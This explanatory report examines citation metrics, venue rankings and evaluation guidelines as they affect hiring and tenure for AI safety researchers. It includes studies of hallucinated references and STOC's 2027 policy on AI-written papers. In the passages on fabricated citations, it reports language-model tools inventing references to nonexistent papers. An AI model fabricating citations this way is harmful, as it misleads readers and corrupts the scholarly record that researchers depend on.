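A fixed citation threshold gets easier to meet if papers cite more. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022, then slightly fewer over the next two years. The number of papers has also grown. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all of that growth in computer science to there being more authors.

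This doesn't mean that every new paper collects more citations, because the citations are spread over more papers. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) examined leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that citations were no longer outpacing the number of papers. At AAAI they fell behind after 2022. The Colorado Springs department's threshold of 30 outside citations is therefore probably much easier to meet than it would have been in the 1990s, but not necessarily easier than it was five years ago.

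AI tools have introduced references to papers that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections. Ordinary errors had always made some references impossible to match, so the researchers measured the increase in unmatched references since language models came into wide use. They estimated about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

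Fabricated citations also appear in papers at the main AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports them in at least 53 NeurIPS papers from 2025, about 1% of the total. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found them in nearly 300 papers at three language-processing conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

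So far, invented references must have had little direct effect on citation counts. By August 2025 they made up about 0.4% of references on arXiv, and a reference to an imaginary paper doesn't necessarily add to a real paper's count. The effect on real references could matter more. Real researchers named in invented references had on average 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable genuine references. Genuine references in the same papers also tended to name prominent authors. If AI tools recommend papers this way, young safety researchers will find it harder to get noticed.

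Zhao and colleagues call this last finding suggestive, and it has another possible explanation. Authors whose papers contained invented references tended to have published little before, and newcomers may cite famous names whether or not they use AI.

### Thresholds and everyday use

*Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed faculty at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities. Most said they consider citations when they evaluate candidates for hiring or promotion. Of those, more than 60% relied mainly on Google Scholar, and people in computational fields were more likely to use it than natural scientists. That is good news for the sample professor, because Google Scholar counts preprints. But the survey doesn't show how much weight faculty give to citations, and lower-ranked universities may behave differently.

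Published h-index thresholds are less common than this everyday use might suggest. Working from physics, Hirsch proposed an h-index of about 10 to 12 for tenure at a major research university and 18 for promotion to full professor. He gave these figures "with large error bars" and advised against basing a decision as important as tenure on any single number. ELLIS expects its Scholars to have an h-index of about 14, while the department at Colorado Springs sets its threshold for individual papers instead.

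With an h-index of 9, the sample professor falls just short of Hirsch's range. Three more citations, one to paper 8 and two to the TMLR article, would raise it to 10 by giving all ten papers at least ten citations. The professor could supply them in their own next two papers. Hirsch foresaw that people who wanted to raise their h-index would target papers just below the threshold. A committee that treats 9 and 10 as meaningfully different is relying on a gap that the candidate can close with three self-citations.

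### Bought citations

Some researchers go much further than citing themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and examined five with suspicious patterns. The ten papers that cited one of these researchers most each cited exactly 45 of the researcher's papers. In another case, a two-page paper listed 29 references to work by one of the five but cited only one reference in its text.

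The team then tested whether anyone could buy citations. They invented a scientist, used a language model to write 20 articles under that name and set up a Google Scholar profile. A company sold them 50 citations, which cost relatively little and arrived within weeks. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) had already shown that false papers could raise real researchers' citation counts. CSRankings ignores citations partly because they can be manipulated.

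Scopus is harder to manipulate than Google Scholar, but a gap between their citation counts isn't always a sign of fraud. In their best year, the five suspicious researchers had 96% fewer citations in Scopus than in Google Scholar, while similar researchers with normal profiles had 43% fewer. The sample professor's count would be at least 38% lower in Scopus, which looks ordinary by this standard.

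A better test is the index that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed to detect bulk citation, which is the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. The five suspicious researchers scored between 23 and 45, while 99% of scientists with at least 100 citations scored 12 or less. A high score is a reason to look at the citing papers, but it doesn't prove misconduct, since a pioneer's papers often appear together in reference lists.

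### Citations as a check on letters

Hirsch recommended the h-index as an "unbiased" way to compare people competing for the same position. Lack of bias is the most attractive argument for citation counts in a tenure case. Letters can be biased, whereas most people who cite a paper aren't trying to help or harm its author's career. If the letters about the sample professor were lukewarm, paper 7's 150 citations would give the committee a good reason to read it and ask why the letter writers hadn't mentioned it.

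Citation counts may be biased toward industry-funded research. Gnewuch and Ruas studied about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Companies may fund better projects or supply computing power that improves results, but their fame may also attract readers. Safety researchers who work with AI companies could benefit from this citation advantage, but those who work only on theory probably won't.

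Citations can also be shallow. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute behind Semantic Scholar, told Communications of the ACM that of 700 papers that cite a work, perhaps 20 really build on it. In the same article Fortnow, then a department chair, said he looked for people whose ideas lead their field, and thought that finding them required reading their work and the letters about them.

The check works best in a large field. In a small one, such as the theory of misalignment, the people who cite a candidate may be the same few people who write the letters, so the two kinds of evidence are not independent. A committee can look for this overlap by seeing who wrote the citing papers. This takes longer than looking up an h-index but much less time than reading the papers.

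## What the data show about the venues and citations of safety papers

AI safety papers in the broad sense have more citations on average than other AI papers, and papers in the narrow sense now appear in large numbers at the main machine learning conferences. Both facts are evidence against the claim that standard measures undervalue safety researchers, but they don't settle it, because the average can be high even if many papers are rarely cited, and a list of accepted papers omits those that conferences rejected or never received. None of these studies measured whether safety researchers do worse in hiring and tenure decisions.

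### Average citations

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, trained a machine learning model to pick out AI safety articles from a database of hundreds of millions of publications. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the model found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. They averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general.

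An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with an average of 33 citations, again compared with 16. The average may have fallen from 33 to 28 only because the later edition covers different years. It dropped the articles from 2017, which had had the most time to gather citations, and added an unusually large number from 2023, which had had the least. The two editions may also differ in which articles they include, since the share with American authors fell from 40% to 30% even though five of the six years overlap.

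ETO deliberately used a very broad definition and warns that its model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. Prominent topics in the earlier edition included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. Theoretical work on misalignment is probably too small a part of this literature to affect the average much. If 500 of the 45,000 articles were on misalignment theory and averaged 2 citations instead of 28, the overall average would be only 0.3 lower.

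The average can mislead even about the broad literature, because a few papers may collect most of the citations. Here are two invented sets of ten papers with the same means that ETO reported:

| | Citations | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety papers | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 20, 230 | 28 | 4.5 |
| Other AI papers | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 25, 45 | 16 | 13 |

The safety papers have the higher mean citation count because of a single paper. The typical safety paper has about a third as many citations as the typical paper in the other set. If each set were one professor's record, the h-index would be 5 for the safety set and 8 for the other.

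A small number of such papers could produce ETO's result. A gap of 12 citations per article across 45,000 articles is 540,000 citations. Ninety papers with 6,000 citations each would account for the whole gap, as would 540 papers (about 1% of the articles) with 1,000 each.

Some papers do have that many citations. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) examined about 15,000 papers grouped by citation links. A 2015 paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, had more than 6,000 citations. In interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, the most cited paper had more than twice as many citations as the next. Both papers are too old to be included in ETO's later average, but they show how unevenly citations can be distributed in these areas.

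The average for AI as a whole has the same weakness, so this matters only if citations are more unequal in safety than in other AI research. Neither of ETO's articles gives medians, which would help show whether they are.

Authorship could also explain part of the lead. Google produced more of ETO's safety articles than any other organisation, and Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded AI papers are more likely to be highly cited.

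Differences in age could bias the comparison in either direction. Safety research roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, so many of its articles were recent, which lowers their average citation count. But AI research as a whole also grew quickly, and safety's share stayed near 2% in both editions. A better comparison would match each safety article with AI articles from the same year and preferably the same venue.

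ETO's figures are good evidence that safety research, broadly defined, does not lack citations as a whole. They are weak evidence about the typical paper and almost no evidence about papers on the theory of misalignment.

### Citations by topic

Studies that compare citations across AI usually have no category for safety. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* covers 106,622 papers but divides them into CSRankings' five AI areas, so a safety paper counts under its conference's area, such as machine learning or computer vision.

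*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 413 safety papers on prompt injection, jailbreaks and hallucination (when a language model presents false statements as fact). The papers appeared between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and November 2024. Of these, 31 introduced benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models or methods.

Excluding self-citations, the benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations and the other 382 papers averaged 47.8. Among papers on prompt injection, both groups averaged about 20. These averages are high for such recent papers. The 382 papers gained an average of 0.114 citations a day, and at that rate a paper would pass the Colorado Springs department's threshold of 30 outside citations in about nine months. However, Chu and colleagues took the 382 papers from four curated reading lists, which probably leave out many papers that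 drew little notice.

The mean is also misleading in these data. The benchmark papers averaged about a third fewer citations than the larger group, but they did slightly better when the researchers compared the two groups by rank. That difference in rank was small enough to be chance. A few very heavily cited papers must have raised the larger group's average.

Chu and colleagues also tested whether citation rates for the 31 benchmark papers differed by venue. They compared papers at conferences that CSRankings recognises, papers at other conferences, and papers that had appeared only at workshops or as preprints. Citation rates seemed to vary among the three groups, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.072). With so few papers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The result still suggests that a safety benchmark can attract many readers without appearing at a recognised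 conference.

Citations were much more clearly related to the authors' prominence. The highest h-index among a paper's authors had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its citations per day. Well-known researchers may write better papers, or people may notice their papers more. If the second explanation is right, citation counts will favour a new assistant professor with a famous co-author over an equally good one who has no such co-author.

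All three topics concern current language models, and many researchers work on them. A paper on how a future system might come to pursue the wrong goals has a smaller audience and might take longer to reach it, as novel work often does, so Chu and colleagues' figures can't be used to predict its citations.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

The claim that safety papers appear in the wrong places had better support a few years ago. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three citation databases for safety research in the broad sense. Of the documents they found, 48% were conference papers and 40% were journal articles. But they stressed that a considerable amount of interesting work never reached refereed outlets and appeared at best as preprints, or else in blog posts and their comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations,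 had decided not to publish most of its work, for security reasons.

The main machine learning conferences have since accepted far more safety papers. A 2026 study used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Based on each paper's title and abstract, the model chose one of four classes: safety in the narrow sense, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general AI capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the narrow safety class.

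| Conference year | Safety's share | Number of safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

Silva found a similar share for 2025, 6.4% across ten conferences. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the two projects used nearly the same classes and language models from the same family. If the models misclassified abstracts in the same way, both counts would be wrong in the same direction.

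The safety papers cluster in a few subfields:

| Subfield | Papers, 2019–2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Scheming and deception by models | 34 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of how ideal agents reason and act) | 27 |
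| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control (limiting the harm a model could do if it worked against its users) | 9 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

The first four account for 73% of the total. Interpretability is a popular area at the main conferences, so a professor who works on it has little reason to complain about venues. Agent foundations, by contrast, had only 27 papers in eight years.

The conferences accepted about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Silva describes the subfield as almost disappearing, based on its share of safety papers, which fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the number of other safety papers grew enormously. A small count doesn't show that the conferences undervalue a subfield, since few people may work on it, and some policy researchers prefer to publish in law or policy journals.

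Established safety researchers seem to account for only part of the growth in safety papers. A further search of the papers' full texts found links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text was available. The number of papers with such links rose thirtyfold, so people in the safety community clearly can publish at these conferences. But most of the growth came from authors with no link that the search could detect. Many of them were presumably machine learning researchers who took up safety topics and already knew how to write for NeurIPS.

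### Rejected or never submitted

A count of accepted papers can't show how conferences treat safety research, because it leaves out the number of submissions. ICLR (2026) reports that the conference received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, or 27.4%. It rejected 8,408, and authors withdrew another 5,042.

Suppose that 8% of the accepted papers, 428 in all, were about safety. Very different histories could lie behind that number:

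| Safety papers submitted | Share of all submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,070 | 5.5% | 428 | 40% |
| 1,562 | 8.0% | 428 | 27% |
| 2,675 | 13.7% | 428 | 16% |

In the first case, referees liked safety papers, and researchers should have submitted more of them. In the last case, safety papers did much worse than average, and the remedy would involve better papers or different referees.

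ICLR posts both accepted and rejected submissions online, so someone could find out which case is closest to the truth. Running the same language model over all 19,525 submissions and comparing acceptance rates by topic would cost little.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a set of acceptance rates by keyword. BestHub's *Why Do Papers with a '?' in the Title* reports that ICLR accepted 16.3% of the 2026 submissions with the keyword "security", 13.5% of those with "backdoor" (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) and 10.8% of those with "poison". These rates are well below the conference's average, but they come from a technology website's summary of a keyword analysis and deserve little weight. Keywords unrelated to safety, such as "quantum" and "tabular", had similarly low rates. The three security keywords also relate to attacks on models, which count as safety mainly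 in the broad sense, so their rates don't show how a paper on misalignment would fare.

Even a proven gap in acceptance rates between safety papers and other papers could have a cause other than bias. A fashionable topic attracts hurried papers, and referees may reject more of them for good reasons. To test for bias, researchers would need independent readers to rate a sample of accepted and rejected papers without knowing the decisions.

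Papers that nobody submits are harder to study. Researchers could take all the safety papers posted on arXiv in a given month, follow them for three years, and ask the authors whose papers never reached a conference whether they had submitted them. This would also test how common Krueger's reasons for staying away are.

### Papers at conferences that CSRankings omits

Silva reports that 97.1% of the 2,182 safety papers in the study appeared at seven machine learning and language-processing conferences, all of which CSRankings counts. The same seven conferences published 97.5% of all the papers Silva examined, so any topic spread across the study's ten venues in proportion to their size would have had almost the same percentage. The study left out workshops, journals and preprints, and its venues did not include SaTML or COLM.

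Papers that count as safety research only in the broad sense were more likely than narrow safety papers to appear at FAccT, AIES or EAAMO, none of which CSRankings counts. These three conferences published about 34% of the papers that Silva classed as ethics, a group that includes fairness and privacy. The share falls to about 24% when the narrow safety papers are included, but the three conferences published only 2.5% of all papers in the study.

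Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in the proceedings of IASEAI's second meeting, gives nearly the same figure. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main subject was something else. This left 6,442 papers. An appendix to the paper's 2025 version lists 814 at FAccT, 535 at AIES and 112 at SaTML, which together make up 23% of the 6,442.

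So CSRankings gives no credit for between a fifth and a quarter of conference papers on safety, broadly defined, and the proportion would be higher if non-archival workshops were included. The sample professor does worse than this average, getting no credit for half of their conference papers. Because the average is taken over papers, not people, some researchers must lose credit for a far larger share of their work. Someone who studies the social effects of AI and publishes mainly at FAccT could have an excellent record and a score near zero.

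The problem may be shrinking. Silva found that the three ethics conferences' share of ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025, as the larger conferences accepted more such papers.

How much of the literature counts as safety depends on the definition. Silva compared how Roytburg and Miller's study and Silva's own classified the papers that appeared in both. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's method classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and most of the rest as ethics. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. A dean who asks whether a department's safety researchers publish in good venues could get quite different answers depending on which definition of safety the department uses.

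### Two separate communities

Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in who works with whom. They labelled each paper by its keywords as purely safety, purely ethics or mixed, then labelled authors by their papers. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

In this network, 83% of collaborations were between researchers of the same kind. Safety and ethics researchers were also less likely to be closely connected to each other through other people. Chains of up to five co-authorships joined 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% with randomly shuffled labels.

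The division is real but less sharp than the first figure suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration arises because a few prolific people generally have many co-authors, and it has little to do with safety and ethics.

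A letter writer from one community may therefore not know the other's work or venues. A department that regards "responsible AI" as a single field might ask a fairness researcher to assess a candidate who studies deception by models. The fairness researcher could reasonably have no opinion on whether the candidate's work matters.

Only 609 of the 6,442 papers (9.5%) mixed the two subjects. Roytburg and Miller write that researchers face high social and professional penalties for crossing the divide, but their data don't measure any such penalties. They studied co-authorship because they considered citations too noisy, so the study can't show whether mixed papers gain or lose citations. It does show that a few mixed or widely connected papers keep the literature connected. When they removed the 400 best-connected papers, the share of safety papers' links that led to other safety papers rose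 from 46.5% to 62%.

A mixed paper might attract readers from both communities, or few from either. Many of the novel articles in Wang and colleagues' study did attract readers from other disciplines. Anyone with Roytburg and Miller's list of papers could check whether mixed papers do too by comparing each one's citations with those of pure papers from the same conference and year.

### Whether safety researchers fare worse

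None of these studies records hiring, promotion or tenure decisions. The written rules of departments and ranking bodies show where a SaTML or workshop paper would lose credit, but a committee that reads the paper can overrule a low count. Demand could also help safety researchers. A department that wants to teach AI safety may accept an unusual publication list, and one that only wants more NeurIPS papers can now get them by hiring a safety researcher.

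To find out, researchers could compare careers. They would identify everyone who became an assistant professor of computer science at a research university in certain years, classify their papers, and match each safety researcher with similar colleagues in other areas. They would then record whether each person was reappointed after the third year, whether they got tenure, and how long they took to become a full professor.

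Choosing what to match on is difficult. Matching people by their number of papers at recognised conferences would hide the disadvantage the study is meant to measure, because a safety researcher whose best work was at SaTML would be paired with someone who had published less overall. The study should instead match on facts from before the appointment, such as the year and university of the doctorate, the supervisor's prominence, the general research area and the standing of the hiring department.

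That comparison would show whether safety researchers fare worse, but testing whether their work is undervalued would also require a measure of quality that didn't depend on venues or citations. Each professor could choose three papers, and experts from the same and neighbouring areas could rate them with the venue names removed. If safety researchers got tenure less often than other researchers with the same ratings, and the gap disappeared among those with similar venue counts, the counts would be the likely cause. Experts often recognise a paper, so removing names wouldn't fully hide its authors, but it would keep a dean's list of conferences from influencing the ratings.

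The field may be too small for this test at present. Suppose that 85% of the matched colleagues get tenure. These are the approximate numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate among safety researchers at the usual 5% level of significance, with one matched colleague for each:

| Tenure rate of safety researchers | Safety researchers needed |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 70 |
| 75% | 250 |
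| 80% | 900 |

Professors hired in 2020 are reaching their tenure decisions about now. The three main machine learning conferences accepted only 26 narrow safety papers that year, so universities are unlikely to have hired 250 specialists in the subject. A study of safety in the broad sense might find enough people, since fairness, privacy and robustness were already established. A study of narrow safety would do better to follow professors hired from 2024 on, whose mid-term reviews begin around 2027 and tenure decisions around 2030.

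Professors who leave would complicate the results. AI companies hire safety researchers, often for much higher pay. A professor who resigns in the fourth year to join one has not failed a tenure review, but some may leave because they expect to fail. Whoever runs the study would have to ask those who left, and perhaps their former chairs, why they did, and report the results with and without them. The study would also miss anyone who never got a faculty job, so a fuller version would start with people finishing doctorates and record their applications, interviews and offers.

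An experiment could give an answer much sooner. Researchers could send an invented publication list, such as the sample record, to several hundred professors who have served on hiring committees and ask whether they would interview the candidate. The list would have four versions, two describing safety research and two describing another machine learning topic. For each topic, one version would keep the three papers at FAccT, SaTML and AIES, and the other would move them to conferences that CSRankings counts. All four would have the same citation counts and numbers of authors.

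If the less recognised venues lowered ratings equally for both topics, safety researchers would have the same problem as anyone who publishes at young or specialist conferences. If safety papers got lower ratings even at NeurIPS, changing the venue lists wouldn't help. Professors may be more careful when they know someone is studying them. A publication list without letters or papers is also a poor substitute for a tenure file, though it is fairly close to what a committee sees at the first cut in a job search.

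## Guidelines for evaluating computer scientists from the CRA and Informatics Europe

Since 1999, computer scientists' associations have advised universities to judge researchers by what they contributed rather than how much they published. This advice suits the sample professor, whose most cited paper appeared only at a workshop, but it requires committees to read and understand the work. AI tools have made this advice more urgent, since a committee can no longer assume that people understand the papers they put their names on.

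### The CRA's memos of 1999 and 2015

David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman wrote the Computing Research Association's 1999 memo for universities that based tenure mainly on articles in archival journals. That standard hurt experimental computer scientists most, because they published at conferences and put many of their ideas into artifacts such as programs, chips and robots.

The memo borrows an argument from the computer scientist Fred Brooks. In a natural science, a newly discovered fact is a contribution, however small. But anyone can write a new program, so computer scientists have to show that their program is better than earlier ones, perhaps faster or able to solve more problems. A tenure committee therefore has to find out whether the candidate's idea caused the improvement and how much the improvement mattered to others.

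Patterson and his co-authors called a venue's quality "useful, but not definitive" as evidence, since weaker venues publish some important papers. They preferred letters from people who knew both the candidate's artifacts and papers. They asked universities that refused letters from industry to start accepting them. They also warned against treating popularity as impact, since a company's programmers can write widely used software that contains no new ideas.

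These tests work well for safety research that produces software. If a professor builds a tool that checks whether a model will help someone plan an attack, the committee should ask whether the tool finds dangers that earlier ones missed, which download counts don't measure.

Accepting conference papers didn't stop committees from counting them. The CRA's next memo, *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (2015), dealt with counting itself. According to Wright (2015), in *Best Practices in Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion*, Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and Fred Schneider of Cornell put it together. They led a committee that worked on it for 18 months, interviewed the heads of more than 75 academic and industry units, and tried out its draft recommendations on department chairs and deans. The CRA summarises the rules as follows:

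| Decision | What to evaluate | Who chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | The top one or two publications | The candidate, who should pick work in which they played a significant role |
| Tenure and promotion | The three to five most important publications, which may include artifacts | The candidate or the outside reviewers |

The hiring rule applies when a committee decides whom to interview, so it covers far more candidates than those on the shortlist. Committees still receive the full CV, research statement and letters, and they can still count the papers on the CV. The memo only recommends that they base the decision on the contributions in the chosen works.

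The memo also covers the third-year review that many assistant professors have. Reviewers should allow for the fact that good research can take two or three years to produce a publication, and longer to show its impact. This would help a safety researcher with one ambitious study and few citations, provided that someone on the committee can judge whether the study is ambitious or just slow.

### The 2025 guidance and evidence of adoption

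In 2024 the CRA convened a new group to update its advice. The guidance that Amato and colleagues published in September 2025 keeps the 1999 position on venues almost word for word. It sets no exact number for the representative papers and artifacts that letter writers should receive, so a department that wants an enforceable limit has to use the 2015 memo.

Several of the newer recommendations should help safety researchers. Amato and colleagues strongly suggest that universities accept some letters from company and government laboratories, which employ many people who understand safety work. For interdisciplinary research, they want committees to treat unusual outputs as first-order contributions where appropriate, and suggest statements of who did what on a team project. A shorter document for deans, which they issued two months earlier, lists datasets, benchmarks and early dissemination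 among the high-impact ways to share research.

The guidance is less helpful for paper 7, the workshop paper with 150 citations. According to the guidance, a preprint may have more citations than its final version, and authors should direct readers to the refereed version. Paper 7 has no refereed version, and the guidance has no advice for committees on influential papers that never get one.

Departments have used the 1999 memo to explain themselves to other disciplines, as the University of Alaska Fairbanks did. Florida State University's computer science department had to give readers of its tenure files context, so it attached the memo as an appendix.

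There is much less evidence that departments adopted the numbers from the 2015 memo. The tenure rules at Colorado Springs, which date from 2020, still call for ten refereed publications. This may be because departments have every reason to pass on the first memo, which makes the case to deans for giving computer scientists more credit, while following the second would mean giving up a convenient habit of their own.

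### Informatics Europe's reports

According to Informatics Europe's *Research Evaluation*, the organization published its first report in 2008, building on the CRA's work. Computer scientists outside the United States often had to explain their discipline to colleagues on hiring committees and had no equivalent of the 1999 memo to cite. Universities everywhere had also started using citation databases created after the memo.

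The published short version, *Research evaluation for computer science*, makes ten recommendations. It says that journals don't necessarily carry more prestige than selective conferences and that software can matter as much as publications. It treats publication counts only as a measure of productivity. It says that citation counts can measure impact, but that evaluators must never use them as the only evidence or to compare people in different disciplines.

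According to the report, evaluators "must not" use the Web of Science database for most of computer science because its coverage has gaps. In 2008, for example, it omitted ICSE, the leading conference on software engineering, but included a workshop held there, where researchers would typically try out ideas that weren't ready for the conference. If a researcher presented an early version of a study at the workshop and the finished version at ICSE, a committee that relied on Web of Science would have counted only the early one.

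The report also describes the g-index, which is meant to give more credit than the h-index for extremely influential papers. It is the largest number n such that a person's n most cited papers have at least n² citations in total. The sample professor's ten papers have 499 citations, more than the 100 needed for a g-index of 10, which is the maximum for ten papers. Without paper 7, the g-index would fall to 9 and the h-index would also fall by one, so the g-index gives no extra credit to someone with so few papers.

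*Informatics Research Evaluation*, a 2018 revision by Esposito, Ghezzi and colleagues, confirmed the earlier findings and extended the ban on comparisons to cover subfields of computer science. It recommended judging researchers on a relatively small number of high-quality publications and artifacts. It also recommended looking at orders of magnitude instead of exact citation figures, which would rule out treating an h-index of 9 as worse than one of 10.

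Esposito and colleagues were more favourable to venue rankings than this caution suggests. They called CORE, now ICORE, an established reference for conferences, and suggested using its ranks alongside Google Scholar for citations, dblp for a clean publication list, and arXiv or similar archives for the papers themselves. Under the 2026 grades, six of the sample professor's ten papers would have no grade, so an evaluator would have to read those papers instead.

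The latest revision goes further both in cautioning against metrics and in supporting conference rankings. The October 2024 draft, Informatics Europe's *Informatics Research Evaluation, Revised Report* (2024), warns that people can manipulate the h-index and gives indicators a limited role in judging individuals. It argues that only peers with expertise in the field can put a contribution in context. But it also recommends ICORE and CSRankings as resources for ranking conferences. Ten national associations endorsed the finished report, according to Informatics Europe's *Revised Report on Informatics Research Evaluation*.

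The draft's advice on software is less consistent. It gives datasets and trained models the same standing as publications, which helps researchers who build safety tests. It recommends rewarding only software work that produces new knowledge, and excludes the maintenance of large systems from research evaluation. Yet it also calls systems that people have maintained for decades "particularly significant achievements". Colleagues could therefore cite the draft for or against giving a professor credit for keeping a widely used set of safety tests working as models change.

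### Where the two associations differ

| Question | CRA | Informatics Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conferences | As good as journals or better | Journals don't necessarily carry more prestige |
| Artifacts | Essential evidence for experimental work; may be among the chosen works | Can be as important as publications |
| Number of works | One or two for hiring, three to five for tenure and promotion (2015) | A "relatively small number" |
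| Venue rankings | Venue quality is useful evidence, but the 1999 and 2025 documents recommend no ranking | Refers evaluators to CORE (2018), then to ICORE and CSRankings (2024 draft) |
| Citation databases | No recommendation in 1999 or 2025 | Against Web of Science; prefers open databases such as dblp |
| Numbers applied to individuals | Use with caution; put quality and impact first | Never as the only evidence, and never to compare subfields |
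| Order of authors | Customs vary by subfield | Ignore it unless the authors explain it |

The associations agree on most points, and Informatics Europe's *CRA recommendations for hiring, promotion and tenure* presents the 2015 memo to its members as an important document. They differ mainly on venue rankings. An evaluator who follows the European advice and looks up a safety paper's venue may not find it, because ICORE and CSRankings both omit FAccT and SaTML. But the European reports are stricter about citation counts, which protects a theorist working on misalignment from comparison with someone in computer vision.

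### Proposals for papers written with AI

In 2026 some theoretical computer scientists began to ask whether a paper still showed that its authors understood the subject. The conference STOC changed its rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools can produce papers that solve important open problems even when the authors don't understand the problem or the area. Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions after a talk.

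The number of submissions was also a problem. STOC had received about 800 in each of the two previous years. Submissions to SODA, another theory conference, had just risen 50%, and ICLR's had gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. If ICLR accepted no more papers than the round before, its acceptance rate would fall to about 9%. It could accept more, but it would still need referees for three times as many papers, and hurried refereeing would make acceptance weaker evidence of quality.

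STOC's 99-member programme committee voted for the new rules, which limit each author to five submissions and end anonymous submission. STOC's call for papers requires authors to post the same version on arXiv before the deadline and disclose any substantive use of AI. Referees may use AI too, but remain responsible for their judgements.

Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk in which at least one of them appears on screen. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets them use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. It doesn't publish the videos, and referees don't have to watch them.

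The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions and received 1,665, according to STOC's public list. The limit may have stopped a few people from submitting dozens of papers, but it can't do much about many authors submitting one or two each.

The videos take time for both the committee and the authors. If one committee member watched each 25-minute talk, the total would be about 690 hours, or seven hours per member, which seems manageable. Sophie Huiberts spends about half a week on a STOC video (*The STOC Video*, Huiberts 2026), but hers are polished videos for the public. STOC ignores production quality, so most authors can spend much less time.

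Using the videos is harder to defend. Referees may reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits, even though STOC describes the written paper as the main thing under review. A shy author, or one speaking a second language, could lose a publication this way despite understanding the work well. Authors can ask the chair for an exception, but they may not know in advance that their talk will count against them.

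Public submissions with names attached could also affect hiring, because anyone can compare them with the accepted papers and work out whose papers STOC probably rejected. A hiring committee could then hold a rejection against a candidate, which was difficult under the old system.

FOCS, the other leading theory conference, hasn't decided what to do. After a meeting in November 2026, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio used the *FOCS community survey* to ask researchers which of the conference's traditional goals, such as selecting the best papers, should remain a priority in 2027. If a leading conference gave up that goal, committees that use its name as a mark of quality would have to find another way to judge papers.

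Some theory faculty have asked hiring committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onward. They also want committees to test how well candidates understand their works, as Fortnow reported. The CRA's 2015 limits covered a whole career and were meant to stop people from publishing too much. The new limit covers only recent work, presumably because older papers are less likely to have been produced mostly by AI.

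Huiberts argues that European institutions solved this problem years ago by asking applicants for three papers. The German and Dutch research funders also judge a track record by a few attached publications, while the European Research Council accepts up to ten. Under a three-paper rule, a new paper helps only if it is better than the applicant's third best, so nobody gains from a quick paper written by a chatbot. Huiberts, who publishes about one paper a year, has had stable employment.

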